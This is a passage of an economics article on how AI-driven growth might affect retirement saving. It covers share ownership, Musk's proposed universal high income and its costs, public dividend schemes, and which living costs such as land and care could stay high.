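If owners received most of the gains, very few Americans would get much, given who owns stock today. The bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1 percent of company shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1 percent owned more than half of US stock wealth, as International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports.

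The richest 0.1 percent of US households held $13.3 trillion in stocks and mutual fund shares, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). The United States has about 135 million households, so that is an average of nearly $100 million for each household in that group.

Some headline figures understate how widely shares are owned because they leave out retirement accounts. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10 percent own 88 percent of the shares that households hold outside such accounts. Many middle-income families own shares only through a 401(k). *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000. Yet by Bessent's figure, 62 percent of households have some money in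 shares.

Total household wealth is less concentrated than stock ownership, mainly because many people own homes. Even so, the top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of U.S. household wealth and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

These figures matter because if almost all income came from capital, it would be distributed much as wealth is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If capital provided almost all income and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Share ownership is even more unequal than wealth overall,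 at 0.9 or above.

### What a small saver could gain

Even a tiny fraction of a very large total can be worth having. If owners' income of 940 were divided as shares are now, the bottom half would receive about 10, compared with 0.4 today. That equals a sixth of all the wages in the tenfold example. However, it would be spread over half the population, and many of those households own no shares.

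But small savers would get that much only if they kept their share of the total as it grew. In the bottom row of the table, each machine earns what it did before, and owners receive more because they have 23.5 times as many machines. A retired man who owns one machine and spends everything it earns still has one machine's earnings at the end of the boom. Someone who reinvests the earnings, or whose fund holds companies that do, can keep their share.

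If a family's shares kept pace with owners' total income, the typical direct holding of $30,000 would grow to $705,000 after inflation. Spending 4 percent of that each year would provide $28,200, more than the average retired worker's Social Security benefit of about $25,100. If the shares grew only fivefold, spending at the same rate would provide $6,000 a year. A family that began with nothing and had no wages to spare during the boom would get nothing in either case.

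Small savers might not keep pace, partly because some of the fastest-growing companies stay private for years, and only large investors can buy into them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by 2025. Their example is xAI, which the Sultan of Oman could invest in but someone with a 401(k) could not. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. Anyone has been able to buy SpaceX shares since June 2026, but by then private investors had already made a fortune from them.

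Many people also own the wrong kind of capital to share much in the gains. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house near Kansas City would gain little from automation, because it does not help anyone build robots and the very rich will not want to live in it. A paid-off house would still save a retired couple rent, but it would give them little claim on what the robots produce.

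Small savers cannot expect to catch up with large ones either. Growth that turns $30,000 into $705,000 also turns $3 million into $70.5 million, and the owner of the $3 million can afford to reinvest a larger share of the income. The $28,200 a year matters far more to someone saving for old age than the gap between small and large savers.

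## Judging the promise of universal high income

People with neither savings nor wages would depend on the government for a share of the abundance, which Musk expects it to provide. On 17 April 2026 he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", in a post that Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces in full. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times (2026). Musk had been contrasting a high income with a basic one since late 2023, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* describes the April post as his most explicit endorsement of federal cheques.

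A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. People keep it when they earn money, though they usually pay tax on their earnings. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, who has supported the idea for decades, argues that Musk has merely renamed it. He says "basic" can mean a base under everyone's other income, and that this base can be high.

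Musk has not said how large the universal high income would be, who would qualify, when the cheques would start or which taxes would pay for them. Particle.news' *Musk Pushes 'Universal High Income' Government Checks to Offset AI Job Losses* reports that the idea came with no bill or funding plan. Who qualifies is especially important for savers. Musk offered the cheques as a remedy for unemployment, and The Washington Times took him to mean payments to Americans whom AI had displaced. A 72-year-old woman who had already retired would not have lost a job to AI, so a scheme for displaced workers might pay her nothing.

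### What it would cost

If "high" means $40,000 a year, about 1.6 times the average retired worker's Social Security benefit, paying it to about 340 million Americans would cost $13.6 trillion a year. That is 41 percent of the roughly $33 trillion the U.S. economy produces annually. The federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the year to September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Even if it stopped all other spending, its revenue would cover only 40 percent of the payments.

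Leaving out children would reduce the cost to about $10.7 trillion, which is still twice federal revenue.

The cheques become affordable if the economy grows enough. They would take a tenth of output if the economy produced about $136 trillion a year in today's prices, roughly four times what it does now. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If growth continued at that unusually high rate, output would reach $136 trillion in 34 years. At 15 percent a year, the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario, it would take ten years.

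A $136 trillion economy could pay for the cheques without a higher overall tax rate. Federal revenue is about 16 percent of output today. The same percentage would bring in about $22 trillion, enough to cover the $21 trillion combined cost of the cheques and everything the government buys now.

This assumes that other spending does not grow, although it usually does when a country gets richer. It also assumes that tax revenue keeps up with output, but most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages and personal incomes. If the labour share collapsed, the government would have to tax owners instead. In the earlier example, where owners receive 940 of a national income of 1,000, a tax of about 11 percent on their income would raise a tenth of national income. Many workers already pay a higher rate. Once the economy has grown that much, whether people get the cheques depends mainly on politics.

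Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach give a far lower cost for a smaller payment. They calculate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of output, compared with more than 9 percent half a century ago. But even $10,000 for every American would take about a tenth of output, so their figure must be a net cost. Suppose two neighbours each receive $40,000 and the richer one pays $80,000 more in tax. The government pays out $80,000, but the net cost is only the $40,000 that moves from one neighbour to the other. Net cost is a better measure of what the rich would lose, but the government would still have to collect the full $80,000.

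However, a high pension would make retirement saving just as unnecessary as a universal high income would. Paying $40,000 a year to the 60 million or so Americans aged 65 and over would cost about $2.5 trillion a year, and Social Security already pays out more than half that amount. The country could therefore afford high pensions long before it could afford a high income for everyone. But Congress has not agreed on how to pay for the pensions it has already promised, even though Social Security's main fund is due to run out in 2032.

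### Whether issuing the money would raise prices

Musk's April post suggests that the government could avoid this problem by creating the money. He wrote that output would grow so much faster than the money supply that there would be no inflation. According to a headline from a few days later, reproduced in *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé, 2026), he went further and said that there would be "massive disinflation" without the new dollars.

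The relation between money and prices can also be written in terms of growth rates:

inflation ≈ growth in money + growth in its speed of circulation − growth in output

Prices stay level if money circulates at a steady speed and the amount of money grows as fast as output. Americans hold roughly $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar accounts. At 2 percent growth, the government could therefore add 2 percent of $23 trillion, or $460 billion, without raising prices. That comes to about $1,350 a person.

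| Growth in output | New money in the first year without inflation | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.5 trillion | $1,350 |
| 4.5% | $1.0 trillion | $3,000 |
| 15% | $3.5 trillion | $10,100 |
| 25.9% (tenfold in ten years) | $6.0 trillion | $17,500 |
| 59% | $13.6 trillion | $40,000 |

If the government issued the full $13.6 trillion while output grew 2 percent, prices would rise by about 56 percent in a year.

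Musk's claim is more plausible in the future he expects. If output grew by 25.9 percent every year, the money supply could grow just as fast, and by the fifth year the government could issue $40,000 a person without inflation. But he mistakenly treats the growth of the money supply as separate from the cheques. The cheques would account for most of that growth, so whether output outgrows the money supply depends on their size.

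Even in that future, several things could go wrong. If growth slowed to 2 percent in an economy ten times the size of today's, new money would pay for only about $13,500 a person each year. People might also spend faster once they know another cheque is coming, and if money circulated 10 percent faster, prices would be 10 percent higher. The Federal Reserve would also have to restrain bank lending, which creates money too, to leave room for the cheques. It would probably do this with higher interest rates, which would make mortgages more expensive.

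Timing is a harder problem, because people need the cheques when they lose their jobs, and output may not have grown much by then. A company that replaces its clerks with AI saves their wages straight away, but it may take years to produce much more.

Widerquist considers Musk's prediction possible but calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking", because nobody can rely on it year after year. He expects the government will at some point have to tax wealthier people so that they spend less when everyone else spends more. A payment funded entirely by taxes adds little to total spending, so it need not raise prices much.

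Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, rejected the proposal outright. In Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, he predicts inflation and says the scheme would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". Inflation is a risk if the government creates the money, and bankruptcy is a risk if it borrows the money. The United States already owes more than $40 trillion. Both warnings are justified at today's output, but they are weak objections to a tax-funded payment in an economy four times as large.

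### What happens when people get cash

Reason objects that paying everyone would cause the joblessness it is meant to relieve. It says research has fairly consistently found that people work less when given unconditional cash, but it names no study.

The largest recent American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, partly supports this. From 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Recipients felt less stress and had less trouble affording food, but these benefits faded after the first year.

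The effect on work was real but small. A permanent $40,000 would probably have a larger effect, since people in the trial knew their money would stop. People working less would matter a great deal if the payments began while the economy still needed most of them to work, because output and tax revenue would both fall, but it would hardly matter if machines did nearly everything.

People in the trial saved a little more but also borrowed more, so their net worth barely changed. If that held for larger payments, people who received them for ten years and then lost them would have little to fall back on.

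A trial with 1,000 recipients spread over two large states cannot show what a national payment would do to prices. Better evidence comes from Kenya, where Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues studied cash grants worth more than 15 percent of the local economy and found that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. But village shops could restock from the next town, and the United States as a whole could not bring in extra housing or nursing care that way.

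### What people have been promised so far

Trump Accounts are the only national scheme of this kind enacted in law. The Treasury pays $1,000 to each citizen child born from 2025 to 2028, once a parent claims the account and requests the money. About 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received it by early December 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). Nearly 70 million accounts existed, but only 27 million had any money in them. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) announced on 1 December that the total had passed $9 billion. That is about $330 per funded account.

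Children born too early for the Treasury's money get less. Michael and Susan Dell are paying $250 each to 25 million of them aged 10 or under, according to California Insider's *Michael and Susan Dell Pledge $6.25 Billion to Seed ‘Trump Accounts’*.

At a real return of 4 percent, someone who withdrew 4 percent of the account each year from the age of 65 would get about $510 a year from the Treasury's $1,000. If the family also paid in the maximum of $5,000 a year until the child turned 18, the account would hold about $810,000 more at 65, enough for another $32,400 a year. So these accounts could pay for a comfortable retirement, but only for children whose parents can save $5,000 a year.

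Musk made his own promise on 19 October, ten days before he called saving pointless. He wrote on X that next year he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America", and that this would be "the first of many", but the post does not oblige him to do so. *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) values the gift at about $10.5 billion, or $146 for each of 72 million children. *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (ABC News, 2026) puts it at about 1.2 percent of Musk's wealth and reports that he gave no details of how he would distribute the shares.

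He may not be able to put the shares in Trump Accounts, since the law requires those accounts to hold funds that track an index. Quartz (2026) pointed this out in July, when SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, promised shares to 2 million of the accounts.

One share would provide about $75 a year from age 65. To give a newborn $40,000 a year in retirement, Musk would have to hand over about 535 shares now. Doing that for all 72 million children would cost $5.6 trillion, about six times his fortune.

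Musk was responding to Anthropic, which had announced a day earlier that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," he wrote.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in its value. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund's shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic has not announced when it will start giving money away. Divided equally, the shares would come to about $218 for each American, but Anthropic has not promised to divide them. It says only that it "might" explore payments to particular groups. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reports that the company did not answer when reporters asked whether the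 public would receive shares directly. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, so the public has no claim on it.

Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November IPO price. Canelakes found that Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Alaska has the best-established public dividend in the United States. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $80 billion and has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000. A retiree who can count on that amount every year for life has the equivalent of $25,000 in savings. But the fund holds over $100,000 for each Alaskan, and a national fund would need more than a year of the country's economic output to hold as much per person.

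In 2021, Altman proposed a national fund that would pay every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, more than half the average retired worker's Social Security benefit. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, and landowners would pay a 2.5 percent tax. No such law exists, but Altman still seems to favour the principle. Fortune reports that he has turned away from basic income and told The Atlantic in April that he preferred "collective ownership".

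| Scheme | Amount | Legal status | Yearly income at 65 for a baby born in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts | $1,000 once | Federal law; a parent must claim it | $510 |
| Musk's SpaceX share | About $146 once | Promise on X | $75 |
| Anthropic's fund | $218 once, if divided equally | Company-owned fund; no promise to pay individuals | $110 |
| Alaska's dividend | $1,000 in 2025, residents only | State law; legislators set the amount | $1,000, if it continues |
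| Altman's 2021 proposal | $13,500 a year | Proposal | $13,500 |

The one-off amounts are based on a real return of 4 percent while the money stays invested and on the retiree spending 4 percent of it a year. If AI made the shares worth ten times what they would be at that return, the federal $1,000, the SpaceX share and an equal part of Anthropic's fund would together provide about $7,000 a year. An American who is 40 in 2026 and lives outside Alaska has no claim on any of these schemes.

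### Who would be left out

Stanciuc reports that Musk promised at the White House better medical care for "everyone in the world", but his cheques would come from the US government. Paying everyone in the world $40,000 a year would cost more than $330 trillion annually, nearly three times what the world produces.

Other governments can tax only the people and companies within their jurisdiction. If a Philippine call centre closes because an American company's AI answers the phones, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, while the profit goes to the United States. The Philippines would still benefit from cheaper imports, but it would have less to sell in exchange for them. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, has said his government is considering a basic income for workers in the areas most exposed to AI, according to Fortune. The government would have to fund it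 from an economy with few large AI companies.

A country can get around this by buying shares in other countries' companies. Norway has invested its oil revenue abroad in a fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the fund owns part of most large American technology companies. Few poor countries have that much to invest. People in poor countries have a stronger reason to save than Americans do but are less able to afford it.

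Migrants could miss out even in rich countries. A child needs a valid Social Security number to have a Trump Account, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026), and the $1,000 is for citizens only. Musk has not replied to people who asked whether his SpaceX shares would go to all children in the country or just to citizens. In spring 2020, the government withheld pandemic payments from many citizens because they had filed taxes jointly with a spouse who had no Social Security number. Congress changed the rule that December.

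A nurse who works in Texas for twenty years and then returns to Manila can take her savings with her, but she might lose a payment that depends on citizenship or residence.

### Whether voters could keep the payments

A retired person would need the payments to continue for perhaps thirty years, and Congress can alter its promises at any time. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no contractual right to Social Security benefits, even after paying the tax. Inflation would also reduce the value of a universal income if Congress didn't raise the payment. At 3 percent inflation a year, a fixed payment of $40,000 would lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years.

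Alaska shows how this can happen. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators have since decided the amount each year. In 2025 they set it at $1,000, less than a third of what the formula still in state law would have provided. But no governor or legislature has dared to abolish the dividend.

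Alaskans still have power because they work and pay taxes to other governments, and their employers need them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that people could lose this kind of power if AI does their jobs. They compare AI with oil because a government that lives on oil revenue does not depend on its people's taxes, so it has less reason to educate them or keep them healthy. Many such governments treat their people badly. Workers who are no longer needed also cannot put pressure on anyone by striking.

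Retirees are an encouraging counterexample. They cannot strike either, but they have protected their benefits for decades by voting. Younger workers have helped them, because they expect to grow old themselves and do not want to support their parents alone. If a few owners paid for everything, they would have no such reason to support the payments, and they could spend heavily on election campaigns or threaten to move their companies abroad. But they would be far outnumbered, and nearly everyone else would vote to keep the payments.

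Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which probably helps explain why its people share the proceeds. Americans would therefore have a better chance of keeping a high income if Congress created it while employers still needed their labor.

Savings carry political risk too, since a government that ignores poor voters could also tax or seize small investors' shares. But taking a nurse's index fund would be harder than cutting her universal income payments. The government could cut the payments by passing a smaller budget, but it would find it hard to take her shares without also taking the same shares from the richest people in the country, who would resist.

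## Judging what would stay expensive

The prices of what retirees buy determine how far their income goes, whether it comes from savings or the government. American households headed by someone aged 65 or over spent an average of $64,445 in 2025, according to Money Talks News' *The Average Retiree Spends $5,370 a Month* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figures for all households in *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) on the day Musk called saving pointless.

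| Yearly spending, 2025 | Households 65 and over | Share of their budget | All households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $23,430 | 36% | $27,790 |
| Transport | $10,109 | 16% | $13,492 |
| Food | $8,226 | 13% | $10,633 |
| Health | $7,986 | 12% | $6,470 |
| Everything else | $14,694 | 23% | $23,520 |
| Total | $64,445 | 100% | $81,905 |

Housing and health take almost half of an older household's budget. Automation is also least likely to lower their prices, because nobody can make more land in popular places and much of health care still needs people. A smaller problem is that people value some goods because others can't have them.

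### What became cheap and what did not

Some things have become almost free. The energy economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2006 that artificial light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. William Nordhaus of Yale found that machines had cut the cost of a calculation by a factor of more than a trillion compared with doing it by hand. American smartphone prices fell 14.9 percent in the year to September 2025, according to official figures in Empower's *Wealth Watch*. At that rate, they would fall 90 percent in about fourteen years.

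But lower prices do not always mean smaller bills. British people used about 6,500 times as much light per head in 2000 as in 1800, so they spent roughly twice as much on it after inflation, even though light had become far cheaper. Statisticians also count a better phone at the same shop price as a price cut, but this doesn't lower the bill of a retiree who was happy with the old one. Empower reports that spending on electronics rose nearly 26 percent in 2025 while prices were falling.

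Housing and medical care have become more expensive. Between 1988 and 2024, American consumer prices overall rose about 2.7-fold, while the official price index for medical care roughly quadrupled. Older households' yearly spending on housing also quadrupled, from $5,551 to $22,193, according to FRED's *Expenditures* (2025). After inflation, that spending rose by about half, though some of the increase paid for larger and better homes.

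Medicine improved too. David Cutler and colleagues calculated in 1998 that heart attack treatment had become cheaper once they counted the extra life it gave patients, but patients still have to pay the unadjusted price.

Workers have coped with rising housing costs better than these figures suggest. According to Market Urbanism, a blog about cities and markets, American housing costs rose only slightly faster than prices in general over 20 years, and wages rose a little faster than housing costs. Retirees don't get that help from wages, since Social Security payments follow consumer prices once a person starts drawing them.

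### Land in places people want

Robots could make homes much cheaper to build, but they couldn't make the land much cheaper. If ten families bid for five flats beside a good hospital and all ten become twice as rich, the price can double and the same five families move in.

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argued similarly in the World Economic Forum's *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014). He wrote that most property wealth lies in urban land rather than buildings, and that technical progress raises land prices because people come to value what technology cannot create. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, note that land-intensive industries now provide a smaller share of jobs and output, yet real estate still makes up more than half of household wealth in major countries. This suggests that land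 can stay expensive even when producers need less of it.

Abundance would not necessarily make land dearer, however. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with goods that machines make, land whose supply is fixed, and other resources. In that economy,

total land rent = (β ÷ γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the economy's stock of resources, q is the cost of one machine-made good, X is the number of goods people buy, and β and γ measure how much people value land and the other resources. Rents rise only if total spending on machine-made goods (qX) falls.

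Suppose those goods take up 50 of the economy's 100 units of resources, and their cost falls by 90 percent. If people buy the same number as before, the goods take up 5 units. That leaves 95 for everything else instead of 50, and rents rise 90 percent. If people buy five times as many, rents rise 50 percent, and if they buy ten times as many, rents do not change.

As light became cheaper, people bought so much more of it that their total spending on it grew. But people can eat only so much, and food takes a smaller share of income than it once did. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Song's model leaves out new construction and people moving house, so it is better for seeing what rents depend on than for predicting them.

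Construction could do a lot to hold down housing costs. If a plot doubles in price but the builder puts twice as many flats on it, the land under each flat costs no more than before. Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, imagines robot crews that work without breaks and finish a house in a day. He expects permit fees to exceed 10 percent of the cost of a new home once other costs fall, and thinks builders with idle robots would press cities to approve plans faster. Market Urbanism expects construction to lag behind other industries even in an AI boom, with robots replacing plumbers last. Even cheap, fast robots would add few flats where the rules forbid tall buildings.

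People might also stop competing for the same places, since someone without a job has no commute and a driverless car makes a distant town more convenient. But housing might not become cheaper overall. When remote work spread during the pandemic, total demand for housing grew because people who worked at home wanted more space, even as demand moved away from some city centres. John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland estimated in 2022 that remote work caused more than half of the 24 percent rise in American house prices between late 2019 and late 2021.

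Retirees can already live far from offices, and many who stay in expensive areas do so to be near family, friends or doctors. AI could make living near doctors less important by providing more medical care at home, but it probably can't do much to reduce the desire to live near family.

### Work that needs people

In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians are nevertheless paid many times more than they were then, because they could otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

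The same thing can happen in a care home. Suppose a carer and a furniture worker both earn $20 an hour, and the furniture worker makes one chair an hour. New machines then let the furniture worker make ten chairs an hour and earn $200. The care home has to pay close to $200 an hour to keep its staff, although each carer looks after no more residents than before. An hour of care, which used to cost as much as one chair, now costs about as much as ten.

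Most workers can afford the higher price of care because their wages have also risen, but a retired woman living on a fixed income cannot unless her savings have grown too.

But the cost disease depends on employers competing for workers, and they would compete less if AI did most other jobs. Care could then stay cheap even if it still needs people. This is most likely in owner-only abundance, where wages stagnate. Care may be cheapest in that future, but people without savings would also have the least money to pay for it.

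Robots could also do some of the caring, though the evidence so far comes from machines much less capable than the ones Musk has in mind. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka reported in 2021 that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots helped care workers rather than replacing them. A robot that could safely wash, dress and lift a frail person might replace them, but it would need dependable hands, which Tesla and its rivals have not yet built.

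People may not want such a robot even if it works. Imas includes nurses and therapists in his relational sector, and he points out that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

Philip Trammell argues the opposite in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He writes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and that the rich ones would not go back to human drivers even if the ride were free. As machines improve, spending time with a human worker means giving up something better.

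Many people would probably rather have a machine than a stranger help them use the toilet at night, but would still want a person to talk to at lunch. If so, the care a retiree cannot do without could become cheap while human company stayed expensive.

Medical bills also depend on patents, not just labour. A drug that costs pennies to make can sell for thousands of dollars while a patent keeps competitors out, and Forethought lists monopolised goods among those that may stay scarce. AI might lower these prices by finding rival drugs.

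Most of what older households spend on health goes to insurance, so cheaper treatment helps them only if premiums fall. Medicare's standard premium should fall if treatment gets cheaper, because the government sets it to cover about a quarter of the cost of doctors' and outpatient services.

Whether health care stays expensive would matter to retirees. After paying for it, the typical retiree has 71 percent of their Social Security left, or 88 percent of their total income, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *How Much Does Health Spending Eat Away at Retirees' Income?* (2026). Kiplinger's *Average Spending by Age for Those 55 and Up* reports an estimate by the fund manager Fidelity that someone who retired at 65 in 2025 will spend $172,500 on health care over the rest of their life. Neither source's figures include long-term care.

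### Goods people want because others lack them

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth cannot give everyone what he called positional goods, whose value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, he wrote, nobody sees better. The house with the best view in town and a place at the most sought-after care home are both positional goods.

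Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested how much people value exclusivity. When they told some participants that a random group of others would be unable to get a product, the amount those participants were willing to pay roughly doubled. The product was identical, and because the participants were anonymous, they could not have been showing off.

AI could create new things to compete over, and a good virtual sea view might satisfy some people who would otherwise pay for a real one, but AI cannot put everyone in the top tenth. That limit is a weak reason to save for a decent old age, because a retired couple can live well without the best view in town. It matters mainly when richer people can outbid them for something they need, such as a ground-floor flat near a clinic.

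### A retiree's budget

Suppose a retiree now spends 100 in total: 35 on housing (half for buildings, half for land), 15 on health and care, and 50 on everything else. This is close to the average older household's budget. The changes below are assumptions, not forecasts, and the retiree keeps buying the same things.

| Item | Today | Change in price | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods and services | 50 | Falls by 90% | 5 |
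| Health and care | 15 | Halves | 7.5 |
| Housing: building | 17.5 | Halves | 8.75 |
| Housing: land | 17.5 | Doubles | 35 |
| Total | 100 | | 56.25 |

The retiree needs about 56, or roughly $36,000 a year for the average older household. Musk is right that such a person could save less. But ordinary goods now cost only 5, so even if they were free, the retiree would still need 51. Land accounts for 62 percent of the new budget.

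| If instead | Total | Average household |
|---|---|---|
| Land does not rise | 39 | $25,000 |
| Health and care falls by 90% | 50 | $32,400 |
| Both of these happen | 33 | $21,100 |
| Land triples | 74 | $47,500 |
| Health and care doubles | 79 | $50,800 |

The retiree saves almost three times as much from land staying at today's price as from care becoming nearly free. Land would have to cost four and a half times what it does now to cancel all the savings on other things.

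Splitting housing costs equally between buildings and land probably overstates what the average household spends on land. American households spend only 63 percent of their housing costs on shelter, on average, and the rest on things such as electricity and furniture, which robots could make cheaper. With 11 for land, 11 for buildings and the other 13 moved to ordinary goods, the total falls to about 41. A tenant who spends half her budget on rent, again split equally between buildings and land, and 15 on care would need about 74.

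Someone who owns a home outright avoids most of the problem. Without rent or a mortgage, the owner in the main example would need about 21, plus property tax, which might rise with the value of the land. Paying off a home is therefore a way to save for the cost most likely to stay high. In 2024–25, 36 percent of homeowners aged 65 or over still had a mortgage, according to Kiplinger's *9 Things You'll Spend Less on in Retirement*. A fixed mortgage payment would stay the same whether land prices rose or other prices fell.

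Averages also hide the high costs of retirees who need the most care. CareScout, a company that surveys American care prices, put the median cost of a private room in a nursing home at $127,750 a year in 2024. Even if robots halved that price, the room would still cost about as much as the average older household now spends on everything.

At the other extreme, some people might manage without savings. Money Talks News reports that couples who both receive Social Security will get an average of $3,355 a month in 2027, or about $40,300 a year. That would more than cover the $36,000 budget if Congress keeps paying full benefits. The average retired worker on their own will get about $26,000 a year, which would be enough only if they spent much less than the average household.

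Even the couple's good fortune depends on dollar prices falling. Social Security payments do not go down when prices do, so each payment would buy more. But if the Federal Reserve kept the average price level steady, the couple would still need about $64,000 a year and their benefits would not rise. They would be $24,000 a year short, and the gains from automation would go to people whose wages or investments had grown.

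## What savings would earn if AI speeds up growth

Musk wrote about "saving money", but people can hold their savings in things other than dollars. Most people with a 401(k) own shares and bonds, which may do well in a future where dollars do badly. The table shows how the main ways to hold savings would probably fare under fast growth, high inflation, falling prices and a bust in which a collapse in AI spending causes a recession. Some of these could happen together. Musk, for example, expects growth to make prices fall.

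| | Fast growth | High inflation | Falling prices | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Gains if interest rates rise | Loses | Gains | Keeps its value |
| Ordinary bonds | Long ones fall in price | Lose | Gain | Usually gain |
| Inflation-linked bonds | Long ones fall in price | Keep up | Keep up or gain | Usually gain |
| Shares | Could go either way | Mixed | Depends on why prices fall | Fall most |
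| Land | Rents probably rise, prices may not | Usually keeps up | Price may fall in dollars | Falls |
| Own home | Still saves rent | Mortgage gets lighter | Mortgage gets heavier | Price falls; losing a job may mean losing the home |

Suppose someone leaves $10,000 in a drawer for ten years. If prices rise 8 percent a year, it will buy what $4,600 buys today. If they fall 5 percent a year, it will buy what $16,700 buys today. A ten-year US government bond paid 5.07 percent in early December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With the interest reinvested at the same rate, $10,000 in that bond would buy what $7,600 buys today in the first case and what $27,400 buys today in the second.

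The government also sells inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. On 2 December the ten-year version yielded 2.91 percent above inflation, which would turn $10,000 into about $13,300 of today's purchasing power over ten years, however high inflation goes. If prices fell, the buyer of a new bond would gain even more purchasing power, because the government repays at least the original number of dollars.

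Whether cash would buy more as goods become abundant depends on the Federal Reserve, which aims for prices to rise about 2 percent a year. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would let prices fall when productivity rises. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) gives his example of a town with 100 firms, one of which learns to produce more cheaply. If that firm cuts its price and the others do nothing, the average price falls. To keep the average steady, the other 99 would all have to raise their prices, which takes effort. In the simplest version of his policy, total spending stays constant. If output then grew 10 percent a year, prices would fall about 9 percent a year, and the buying power of cash would grow as fast as the economy even if it earned no interest.

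### Why growth raises interest rates

Suppose a woman spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $55,000 next year. In the textbook version of marginal utility, an extra dollar will be worth 1 ÷ 1.10 as much to her next year, because she will be 10 percent richer. She is also slightly impatient and values anything a year away 1 percent less. She will therefore give up a dollar now only if she gets back at least 1.10 × 1.01, or about $1.11, in a year. If a bank offers her 3 percent interest, she would rather spend the money, or even borrow to spend more now.

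If most people were in her position, few would lend and many would want to borrow. Borrowers would have to offer more until enough people agreed to wait. Companies would add to the pressure by borrowing to build data centres and robot factories. Economists summarise the lenders' side in the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the yearly growth in what people spend, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when growth is 2 percent, and 11 percent when growth is 10 percent.

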